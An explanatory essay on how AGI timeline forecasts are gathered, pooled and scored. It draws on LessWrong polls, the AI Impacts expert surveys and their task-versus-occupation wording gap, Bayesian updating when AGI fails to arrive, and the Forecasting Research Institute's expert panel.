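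Three months later, LessWrong users could register predictions by clicking on a scale inside a post. The post defined AGI as one system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The questions on timelines covered whether AGI would come from deep learning with small changes, from one to three further insights of similar importance, or from more than three, and whether progress would stall first, but not when AGI would arrive. One user put 70% on another "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, before AGI arrives. Answers like these help explain why people disagree about dates, but no one can calculate a median year from them.

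The clicks were not independent either, because readers could see who had predicted what. One participant wrote of trying, this time, not to be swayed too much by the others. One question mistakenly asked about a doubling of world GDP growth when its author meant a doubling of world GDP, which is a much more dramatic event. People had already answered, so the author left the faulty version up and added a corrected one next to it.

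People might also mean AI safety researchers, who overlap with LessWrong users, but the census does not identify them separately. In 2024, 24% of those who answered said they belonged to the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, and another 29% said "sorta", but people can belong to that community without doing research. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* is better suited because it sampled alignment researchers separately from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. It also asked people to predict what their own community thought. A timelines survey would benefit from the same question, because anyone who says that LessWrong's median is too early is also guessing what the median is.

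In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about whose judgement they relied on for AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting transformative AI. If many users adopt the same few people's dates, a survey of hundreds contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. But the fact that respondents often named themselves is some evidence against treating a few authors' forecasts as representative of everyone else's.

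A forecast can depend on who is asked. In 2022, a group of eleven forecasters answered questions about AGI, using a definition from the FTX Foundation, a charity. Together they gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, with individual answers from 10% to 70%. The five who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining the group gave a combined figure of 26%, though five people are too few to support a general conclusion. Both figures imply a median later than 2042, and a LessWrong reader of the time might well have quoted these forecasters.

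Kokotajlo believed in 2022 that his timelines were shorter than the median LessWrong user's, but how much shorter depends on the survey question. His date of about 2029 was earlier than at least three quarters of the singularity answers given weeks later, but only a year earlier than the median of the 2023 answers about experts' tasks.

### The Effective Altruism Forum's answers two years later

In the winter of 2025–26, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site with many of the same readers, copied the census's two questions so that people could compare the results. *Quick polls on AI timelines* reports medians of 2035 for AI that does experts' intellectual tasks, which the author calls AGI, and 2038.5 for the singularity.

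| | LessWrong, December 2023 | Effective Altruism Forum, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual tasks of human experts | 2030 | 2035 |
| Singularity | 2040 | 2038.5 |
| Gap between the medians | 10 years | 3.5 years |

When asked about experts' tasks, about 15% of Forum users named 2030 or earlier, whereas at least half of LessWrong's respondents had done so two years before. This suggests that Forum users expect slower AI progress, but the singularity answers suggest the opposite by a small margin. The dates alone don't show which comparison is the better guide, because the sites, the years and the format all differed.

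The format of the Forum poll affected its results. LessWrong's respondents could type in any year, while Forum voters chose from 21 points running from 2026 to "later" and "never", with most years after 2030 left out. The median of 2038.5 is halfway between two neighbouring options, 2037 and 2040, so the two middle voters must have chosen one each. The author estimated that the AGI median would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale. Forum voters also had more freedom to interpret "singularity". The post listed several senses, including explosive economic growth and a point beyond which nobody can predict, and one participant used a doubling of physical resources every year or faster.

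The author did not claim that the voters represented the Forum. They suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines, so that effective altruists as a whole would give later dates. The polls were also small compared with the census. The same author's poll on whether to slow AI down drew 39 votes.

A third question asked when the world would "get crazy". The median answer was about one year later than the median for AGI, but the typical gap between each voter's two answers was about three years. These figures can differ because the person with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. The ten years between LessWrong's two medians may therefore also differ from the typical gap between one person's answers.

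### The middle person's forecast and the group's forecast

Even if everybody agreed on whom to ask and on the exact question, there would still be more than one way to calculate the community median. The census collects one year from each person and reports the middle one. For the singularity question, each of those years is already that person's own median, so the result is a median of medians. A pooled median instead combines everyone's probabilities into a single forecast and takes the year in which that forecast reaches 50%.

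Suppose that a community has three members, Ana, Ben and Carla, who give these probabilities that AGI will have arrived:

| By the end of | Ana | Ben | Carla | Middle of the three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 54% | 49% | 4% | 49% | 36% |
| 2030 | 60% | 55% | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| 2033 | 73% | 68% | 9% | 68% | 50% |

Ana's median year is 2029, Ben's is 2030 and Carla's is after 2033, so the median of their medians is 2030. But the average probability they give for 2030 or earlier is (60 + 55 + 5) / 3 = 40%, and it does not reach 50% until 2033, so averaging their probabilities gives a community median three years later.

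The difference comes from Carla. Her answer affects the median of medians only by being later than Ben's, so that median would not change if she raised her probability of AGI by 2030 from 5% to 45%. But the average probability would rise to 53%, which would move the pooled median to 2030 or earlier. The pooled median can also be earlier than the median of medians. If two people put 40% and 45% on AGI by 2030 and a third puts 95%, the middle person's median is after 2030, but the average is 60%, so the pooled median is 2030 or earlier.

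Another way to pool forecasts is to take the middle probability for each year instead of the average, as in the table's fifth column. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines AI researchers' answers this way. With an odd number of people, this method always gives the same year as the median of medians. With three people, for example, the middle probability reaches 50% when a second person's probability does, which is also the middle of the three median years.

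The organisers of LessWrong's 2020 thread combined full distributions from 14 users, using weights that depended on how many votes each forecast had received from readers. If Ana and Ben had 10 votes each and Carla had 40, the pooled probability for 2030 would be (10 × 60 + 10 × 55 + 40 × 5) / 60 = 22.5%. This method gives readers who did not post a forecast some influence on the result. But people vote for comments because they are clear, funny or well argued, so those who voted for Carla's comment did not necessarily agree with her dates.

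The best rule depends on what the number is for. Averaging respondents' probabilities suits someone planning around the group's opinion as a whole, because the average reflects how confident the sceptics and enthusiasts are, but a single unserious respondent can distort it more easily. The median of medians is closer to what most people would understand by the view of the median LessWrong user. It is also the only one of these figures that can be calculated from the census, because respondents didn't give the probabilities needed for an average.

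The choice between the median and the mean can decide whether the community turns out to have been wrong. If 2030 ends without AGI, a critic can cite the community's median forecast of a 55% chance to argue that it leaned the wrong way, while a defender can cite the mean of 40% to argue that it leaned the right way.

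## How far a year without AGI counts against a forecast

A forecaster whose median year for AGI is 2029 gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If 2026 or even 2029 ends without AGI, nothing has happened that the forecaster thought unlikely. Its absence still counts somewhat against the forecast, because people with later medians thought it more likely. How much it counts depends on how the forecaster spread their probability over the years, which the median alone doesn't show.

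### Updating when nothing happens

Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster gives, at the outset, to AGI arriving by the end of year t. If year s ends without AGI, the forecaster must drop whatever they had put on the years up to s and scale up the rest, 1 − F(s), so that it adds up to 100% again. The new probability of AGI by year t is

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Setting this equal to one half gives the new median, the year when the original F reaches (1 + F(s)) / 2.

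Forecaster A, whose six-year table appeared earlier, gave 40% to AGI by the end of 2028 and had a median of 2030. If 2028 ends without AGI, her new median is the year when her original running total reaches (1 + 0.40) / 2 = 70%, which is 2035, five years later than before. The shift is large because 2028 was her most likely year and she put all her probability on so few dates.

The rule covers only the absence of AGI. Forecasters also watch what AI systems can do, and that evidence can easily outweigh a few years without AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has published a history of both men's forecasts, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It gives Lifland's median for AGI as 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025. His median moved 29 years earlier even though AGI did not arrive in that time, partly because AI did better than he had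 expected on tests of mathematics and research engineering.

### What four years are worth as evidence

Suppose that at the end of 2022 Dora's median for AGI is seven years away, at the end of 2029, and Emil's is 25 years away, at the end of 2047. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of a year, its chance of arriving that year is always the same. That chance is about 9.4% for Dora and 2.7% for Emil. If the median is m years away, the probability of no AGI within n years is (1/2)^(n/m).

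Dora's forecast gives a (1/2)^(4/7), or 67%, chance that AGI will not arrive in the four years to the end of 2026, and Emil's gives (1/2)^(4/25), or 90%. If it has not arrived by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.895 / 0.673, or about 1.33 in Emil's favour. Someone who started out 50% confident in each forecast should then be 57% confident in Emil's.

If 2029 also ends without AGI, the ratio is 1.65 and the bystander's probability rises to 62%. A ratio of 10, which would move even odds to 91%, takes about 32 years. That would be in 2055, seven years after Emil's own median.

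Kokotajlo's median was 2029 when he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, but the AI Futures Project says it fell to 2027 in December 2022, the month of the argument. If Dora's median is the end of 2027 instead, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 falls to 57% and the ratio rises to 1.56. The bystander ends up at 61%, so using Kokotajlo's newer date makes little difference.

### A peaked forecast is easier to test

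A constant yearly chance spreads probability over many decades. Suppose Fay has the same median as Dora but is much more specific about the timing. She gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2029, 70% by the end of 2030 and 95% by the end of 2032.

| No AGI by the end of | Emil's probability | Dora's probability | Fay's probability | Ratio, Emil to Dora | Ratio, Emil to Fay |
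|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90% | 67% | 95% | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| 2029 | 82% | 50% | 50% | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2030 | 80% | 45% | 30% | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| 2032 | 76% | 37% | 5% | 2.04 | 15.2 |

At the end of 2026, the absence of AGI slightly favours Fay over Emil, despite her much earlier median. If AGI is still absent six years later, that counts heavily against Fay's forecast, while Dora's has lost only a factor of two. Fay and Dora also have to revise by different amounts. If 2029 ends without AGI, Fay's median moves to spring 2031 and Dora's to the end of 2036.

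A critic who wants a quick test should therefore ask the forecaster for both a median and the years that would surprise them. Many AGI forecasters would give an answer closer to Dora's than to Fay's. The AI Futures Project, which people often cite for very short timelines, says it is highly uncertain and cannot confidently name a specific year.

### Barnett's four years

Barnett's forecast of December 2022 is a good real case, because he gave a median and a mode, each with and without delays:

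| | Mode | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everything considered | 2035 | 2047 |
| If nothing causes a delay | 2029 | 2037 |

The event was the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, measured from its previous peak, or something of comparable significance. Measuring from the peak excludes recoveries. If world output fell by a quarter, returning to its old level would require 33% growth, which could happen without AI. The 30% threshold is very high. Barnett noted in *Updating my AI timelines* that even the fastest-growing countries had reached only about 14%. The clause about comparable significance is harder to judge, though he later explained that he meant a radical change in how people live, or human extinction.

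A critic cannot fairly treat either mode as a deadline. If AGI's economic effects have a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2037, that 50% is spread over the 15 years from 2023 to 2037, so the probability for the most likely of those years could be as low as a little over 3%. Barnett could have called 2029 the most likely year and still been more than 90% sure that 2029 wouldn't be the year. One reader objected that a mode 12 years away looked too close for a median 24 years away, and guessed that 2040 was more likely than 2035. Barnett agreed that the mode looked much too near, but said that it came from a model with a highly skewed distribution and encouraged the reader to build their own model.

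The medians are fairer targets for criticism. Barnett's 50% probability that the event happens by 2047 is unconditional, so a critic may hold him to it. But a 50% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event occurs, so the outcome in 2047 can only show whether his forecast was better or worse than someone else's.

The 2037 median applies only if nothing causes a delay. Barnett also said that, on this condition, he would "weakly bet" on transformative AI before 2039. If governments impose strict limits on AI in 2030, the critic has to treat the forecast as void, neither right nor wrong.

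### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

A forecaster can consistently hold both medians, because the earlier one assumes that nothing interferes with AI and the later one allows for interference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of no interference, in which case the event has a 50% chance of happening by 2037, and that interference would cut that chance to 10%. The unconditional probability by 2037 is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%, so the unconditional median is later than 2037. The forecaster can honestly give the earlier date to someone who asks what the technology allows and the later one to someone who asks what will happen.

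The condition can also make a forecast impossible to test. Barnett allowed for deliberate slowdowns, disasters unrelated to AI, and a 15% chance that his whole picture was "fundamentally wrong". Observers could recognise a treaty or a war, but no particular event would mark the picture as fundamentally wrong. If 2037 passes with no interference and no transformative AI, a forecaster who excluded that 15% could always say that this was the excluded case. The unconditional forecast doesn't allow that excuse, which is a good reason to publish it as well.

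A forecast that assumes no delay needs to define "delay". One reader of Barnett's post argued that a worldwide tax that doubled the price of AI chips would delay AI by only months, because the effective computing power available for AI was doubling more than once a year. Barnett thought there was a more than 10% chance of controls drastic enough to cut the largest developers' effective computing power by over 99%. At one doubling a year, a 99% cut would take between six and seven years to make up. Forecasters should say whether they are excluding both policies or only the drastic one.

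The answer also depends on which event is being forecast. Another reader expected regulation mainly to hold back the use of AI across the economy, with little effect on when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. A law against replacing workers with AI would delay Barnett's 30% growth, but it would not excuse a missed forecast of what AI systems can do.

For more than a year after it published *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project did not make clear whether its forecasts accounted for slowdowns such as government intervention. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their supplementary materials implied that they had adjusted for such slowdowns, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They said their forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

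In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they meant roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also urged the industry to pause. If companies follow that advice, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right, and it can be tested only on what it implies for the months before the pause. This isn't a fault in the advice, and a warning is more useful if it describes what happens when people ignore it.

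### A denial that one event would refute

A single event could discredit a near-certain denial in a way that it could not discredit Barnett's forecast. The Effective Altruism Forum reader put the probability of AGI by 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. If AGI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio favouring someone who gave it 50% over this reader will be more than 5,000. A bystander choosing between the two forecasts who began 99% confident in the reader's would end up less than 2% confident in it.

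If 2035 passes without AGI, the sceptic gains much less. The likelihood ratio in their favour is only about 2, because the rival had given that outcome 50%. A bystander who started at even odds between the two forecasts would move to 67% for the sceptic's. The sceptic has risked nearly all of their credibility for this modest gain, which makes sense only if they are as sure as their forecast implies.

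The Brier score captures little of this risk. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.9998 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.98, which is nearly the same. Measured by likelihood ratio, the lower forecast is a hundred times worse. The likelihood ratio is the better measure here because the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters a lot in practice when the event would change the world.

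Refuting the prediction still requires agreement that AGI has arrived. This sceptic had already complained that some people call o3 AGI, and would presumably reject a similar claim in 2035. A prediction this confident needs an exact definition more than a 50% forecast does, because its author has much more to lose from a disputed case.

### When the median keeps receding

Someone like Dora, who gives AGI a constant yearly chance, is correct to keep putting it the same number of years away, though people often mock forecasters for doing so. Her median is seven years away at the end of 2022, and if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026 and she has learned nothing else, it is still seven years away. Someone rolling a fair die until they get a six is in the same position. Their chance of getting one within the next four rolls is slightly over 50%, both at the start and after 20 failures.

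A forecaster can honestly move their median date back by more than one year for each year that passes. Suppose Gus splits his confidence equally between Dora's view and Emil's. At the end of 2022, his median is in mid-2035. Four years without AGI lower his confidence in Dora's view to 43%, and his median moves to the autumn of 2040, more than five years later. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project described a related effect to a reader, saying that a year of data should usually reduce uncertainty, but that a forecaster may become less confident if AI starts to look further off, because the probability spreads over more years in the long tail.

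A commentator who repeats "seven years" to avoid being wrong would produce the same sequence of medians as Dora. Telling them apart requires the probabilities each gave at the time. Each year, Dora has to give a 9.4% chance that AGI arrives in the coming year. On her view, ten years without AGI had a 37% chance and 30 years had a 5% chance, so her record gradually counts against her even though she updated correctly every time. Someone who gave 40% each year would have similarly strong evidence against their forecast after five or six years.

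The rule also applies to probabilities for a fixed date. Suppose that at the end of 2022 Dora gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 50% chance. After one uneventful year, the rule lowers this to 45%. If she writes 60% instead, something else must have changed her mind, and she should be able to name it. She shouldn't be able to predict the direction of that change, because if she expects next year's news to persuade her that AGI is closer, she should already have raised her probability. In December 2022, a reader told Barnett that his median would be at least five years earlier within a year. Barnett replied that he was already trying to allow for GPT-4, which he expected to be very impressive.

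Kokotajlo's record is long enough to examine in this way:

| Date | Median year for AGI | Reason he or his group gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 2029 | Trends in AI and models of the computing power AGI would need |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Mostly public information |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about what benchmarks leave out, and slower gains from the first stage of training |
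| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier than in January 2026, when it was December 2030 | Faster progress in coding than expected |

A year in which AI progress speeds up can still count against the fastest forecasts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but far too slowly to reach eight hours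 by then.

Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030. That is a shift of more than three years in a single year, when Dora's would have moved by one. The shift alone could easily look like evasion, but he gave reasons as he went, and in 2026 his median moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the first part of that reversal to METR's newer measurements and to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. In November, he joined the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which was then seven weeks away, and someone trying to avoid refutation would be unlikely to choose a year so close.

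The AI Futures Project compiled the record and inferred some early figures from answers to other questions. The definition also changes between entries. An entry for November 2020 is about a "point of no return", and one from 2023 is about automating 99% of remote jobs, so small differences between entries may reflect the wording.

The November revision also shows that evidence can arrive much faster than it does from waiting. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. If a rival model had assigned it 20%, this observation alone would favor the rival by a likelihood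 ratio of more than 5. Emil would need over 22 uneventful years to gain that much on Dora. However, METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Some readers thought the forecasters should have updated sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace of development. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar error in the figures he had published in March 2025 for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. By October 2026 he could see that they were too slow. Ramez Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, saying that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter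 tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

The end of 2027 will probably do only a little to settle which forecast is better. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues call it likely. If those mean 45% and 60%, and the year passes without one and without a deliberate slowdown, the result favors Mowshowitz's forecast by a likelihood ratio of 55/40, or about 1.4.

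## Expert surveys in which the wording moves the date

In the 2023 LessWrong census, two questions about advanced AI had medians ten years apart. Surveys of professional AI researchers show a much larger gap between two questions that seem to describe almost the same event. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four of these surveys since 2016. The best documented is from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could outperform humans at every task, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116. A journalist could honestly cite either year as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to overtake people.

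### How the survey produced its dates

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 20,066 people. It began with two trial groups of 1,003 people, offered payment to only one, and after comparing the response rates offered everyone $50. About 15% of the people it reached took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views about AI's dangers less reason to reply than a more specific invitation would have.

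The organisers then assigned questions at random. One group, which gave 1,714 answers, estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another, which gave 774, estimated when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Because assignment was random, differences between the people in each group are very unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years.

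A further random split concerned the form of the answer. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, such as the next 10 or 20 years. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts in 2024, published the raw answers:

| Median answer, October 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
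|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

The typical researcher's chance for 2043 was about 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on which question they received. In the questions about tasks alone, the combined answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years when researchers were asked for years, and after 34 when they were asked for probabilities.

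To get a single date, the organisers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth, lopsided curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. The curve gives a probability for every year, including years nobody asked about. The organisers then averaged everyone's curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

The 2116 date depends heavily on those curves. Half of the people asked the occupations question gave no probability for anything more than 50 years ahead, and their median answer for 50 years was 10%. If someone's last answer is 10% for 2073, the shape of the fitted curve determines when it reaches 50%, because the person gave no later estimate.

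### Why occupations might take 69 years longer

The forecasts put full automation of occupations later than machines' ability to do every task. This is strange because, if an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities.

The two questions may describe the same event, in which case wording alone explains the gap. The blogger Scott Alexander favours something like this explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He points out that many of the respondents had built vision programs or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. Small changes in a question easily influence people who make up an answer on the spot. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays"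 serve in the military than "homosexuals".

Another possible cause is that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who feared a war or a collapse would therefore give a later date for occupations. But this can explain only a small part of the gap. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance within 20 years if there is no disruption, and no chance if there is. To arrive at 2% overall, they would have to think disruption about 93% likely (0.07 × 30% is roughly 2%), and few researchers can have been that pessimistic.

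The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Before people answered about all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They then reached the main question with a hard-to-automate job in mind, while people asked about tasks had no such reminder.

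An older survey suggests how much those last jobs can matter. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, but raising the threshold to 99% doubled that time to 50 years. Researchers could test the later surveys directly by asking some people the occupations question without the questions that led up to it.

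Respondents may also see a job as more than a collection of tasks. A "task" may suggest a short assignment with clear instructions, whereas a surgeon must also decide what needs doing and cope when the plan fails. The commenter in the 2022 argument made a similar distinction when predicting that people would use AI only for short, self-contained work. If so, respondents' two dates are consistent, but the tasks date is a forecast of something much weaker than AGI.

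Grace defends the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The team knew from earlier rounds that answers depend on wording, so it kept every version of the questions and drew attention to the differences. She says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. This is a good defence of the survey, and also a reason not to quote one of its dates alone. If the team had dropped the occupations question, the results would have looked more consistent, but readers would not have seen the effect of the wording.

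### One date from both questions

Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one also gave the later date, for occupations. He concluded that publishing two dates lets people choose the one they prefer, and that the survey should have a single headline result.

He treated the two questions as versions of one question and pooled the answers, giving each version equal weight. He also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through all three of a person's answers, which gamma curves often can't do. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve turned it into 99.98%. Such errors hardly affected the combined result. The choice between the mean and the median of people's probabilities mattered more, and he chose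 the median.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original method gives even stranger results for occupations alone, where the average probability does not reach 80% until 2843. A sizeable minority of researchers thought full automation might take many centuries, and their low probabilities hold the average down long after the date by which most others were nearly certain it would happen. The median is much less sensitive to them.

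A weakness of pooling is that the combined date, 2073, may be far from what most respondents would say to either question. If the questions describe different events, the pooled date describes neither. Adamczewski replies that the organisers had already combined two forms of question that gave very different dates, one asking for years and the other for probabilities. Anyone who objects to pooling on principle would have to publish those separately too. This is a fair point about consistency, but it could equally support publishing four dates.

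He acknowledges that much of this is judgement. He has only moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in preferring the median probability to the average. His more useful advice is to stop quoting a year for a 50% chance and to say instead that researchers think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. Even this summary hides wide disagreement, since the middle half of the researchers' probabilities for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%.

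### The dates since 2016

Grace's team ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings, the date for tasks moved five years earlier and the date for occupations moved 18 years earlier:

| Survey | People included | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
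|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap was the smallest yet, but still more than ten times the latest change in the tasks date. Comparisons over time are safer than any single date, because the wording stayed almost the same and so probably biased each round similarly. Researchers have moved their dates earlier on both questions since 2022.

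The fourth survey had a low response rate of about 10%. The organisers think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. The answers were about 21 months old when they were published, so they cannot reflect anything researchers learned from the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

Researchers' dates had been much steadier before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "every or almost every" task that humans can do, and the 50% year was 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. The looser "almost every" wording made almost no difference compared with the 2016 survey, although it might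 have been expected to produce an earlier date. The effect of a change in wording is hard to predict without testing it.

### Letting a panel's future opinion decide

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried another way to settle what counts as AGI. Since 2025 it has run a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of what these experts and members of the public believe about AI's future. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, also take part.

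*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

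Leaving out the condition overstates the chance of AGI by 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would put that chance at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Their unconditional median would be later than 2050, in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%.

Strictly speaking, these experts were forecasting a vote, because the question resolves "yes" when most panelists say that AGI exists, even if outside observers disagree. Forecaster A's trial of office assignments needed someone to run it, whereas a panel can use whatever evidence exists. The panel also doesn't need rules that foresee every awkward case.

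If a majority of the panel decides when AGI has arrived, panelists must predict how the panel will vote as well as how the technology will develop. If AI met the definition in 2040 but most of the panel didn't agree that it had until 2044, the correct forecast would be 2044. The result could also depend on who joins or leaves the panel over the decades. Some members will be judging their own forecasts, and those who named a late year may be slow to admit that AGI has arrived. Still, a majority vote depends less on one person's opinions than the method used in an earlier tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters there gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

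Researchers already disagree about whether AGI is here. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them online, using a looser definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, which puts the median answer in the three-to-five-year range. The poll was small, and its respondents may differ from the institute's panel in many ways. Still, it shows that experts voting on whether AGI has arrived may disagree, rather than simply confirm something everyone has already noticed.

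### When a share of votes became a probability

The panel's first survey, in 2025, contained a question that also relied on a future vote, and its results caused an argument. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and estimated what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for reality. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

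A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Two invented panelists show how much the difference matters. Hana is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, because she expects mixed progress and a divided panel. Ivan sees a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise expects nobody to. Ivan's expected share is 0.23 × 100% = 23%, so both enter the same answer. If asked for the probability that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, Ivan would say 23% and Hana would say almost zero.

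One of the report's authors defended the question, arguing that panelists' predictions about one another can draw on the wisdom of the crowd, and that the institute can reward accuracy because a question about a future vote has a definite answer. He accepted that the write-up had not made this approach clear. These are reasons to ask the question, but they don't make a vote share equal to a probability. The two are sure to match only if the panel will be unanimous. One panelist admitted that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the vote. In December 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

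The AGI question does not have this flaw, because its answer depends on whether a majority agrees. That is a yes-or-no event, so a forecaster can give it a probability.

The critic also complained that even the "slow" scenario required a great deal of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic thought this was close to AGI, and that calling it "slow" and offering no slower option could influence people's expectations.

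The author replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered any future with less progress. He added that some panelists thought it had already been achieved. Another defender argued that if the slow scenario had seemed wildly ambitious, panelists would have expected it to win more than 28% of the votes. The critic answered that nobody can detect an effect of wording from the results of one version. The critic was right, since the AI Impacts team discovered its gap between tasks and occupations only because it asked both questions. The best-match rule gave panelists who expected very little progress an answer to choose, but the label may still have changed everyone else's answers.

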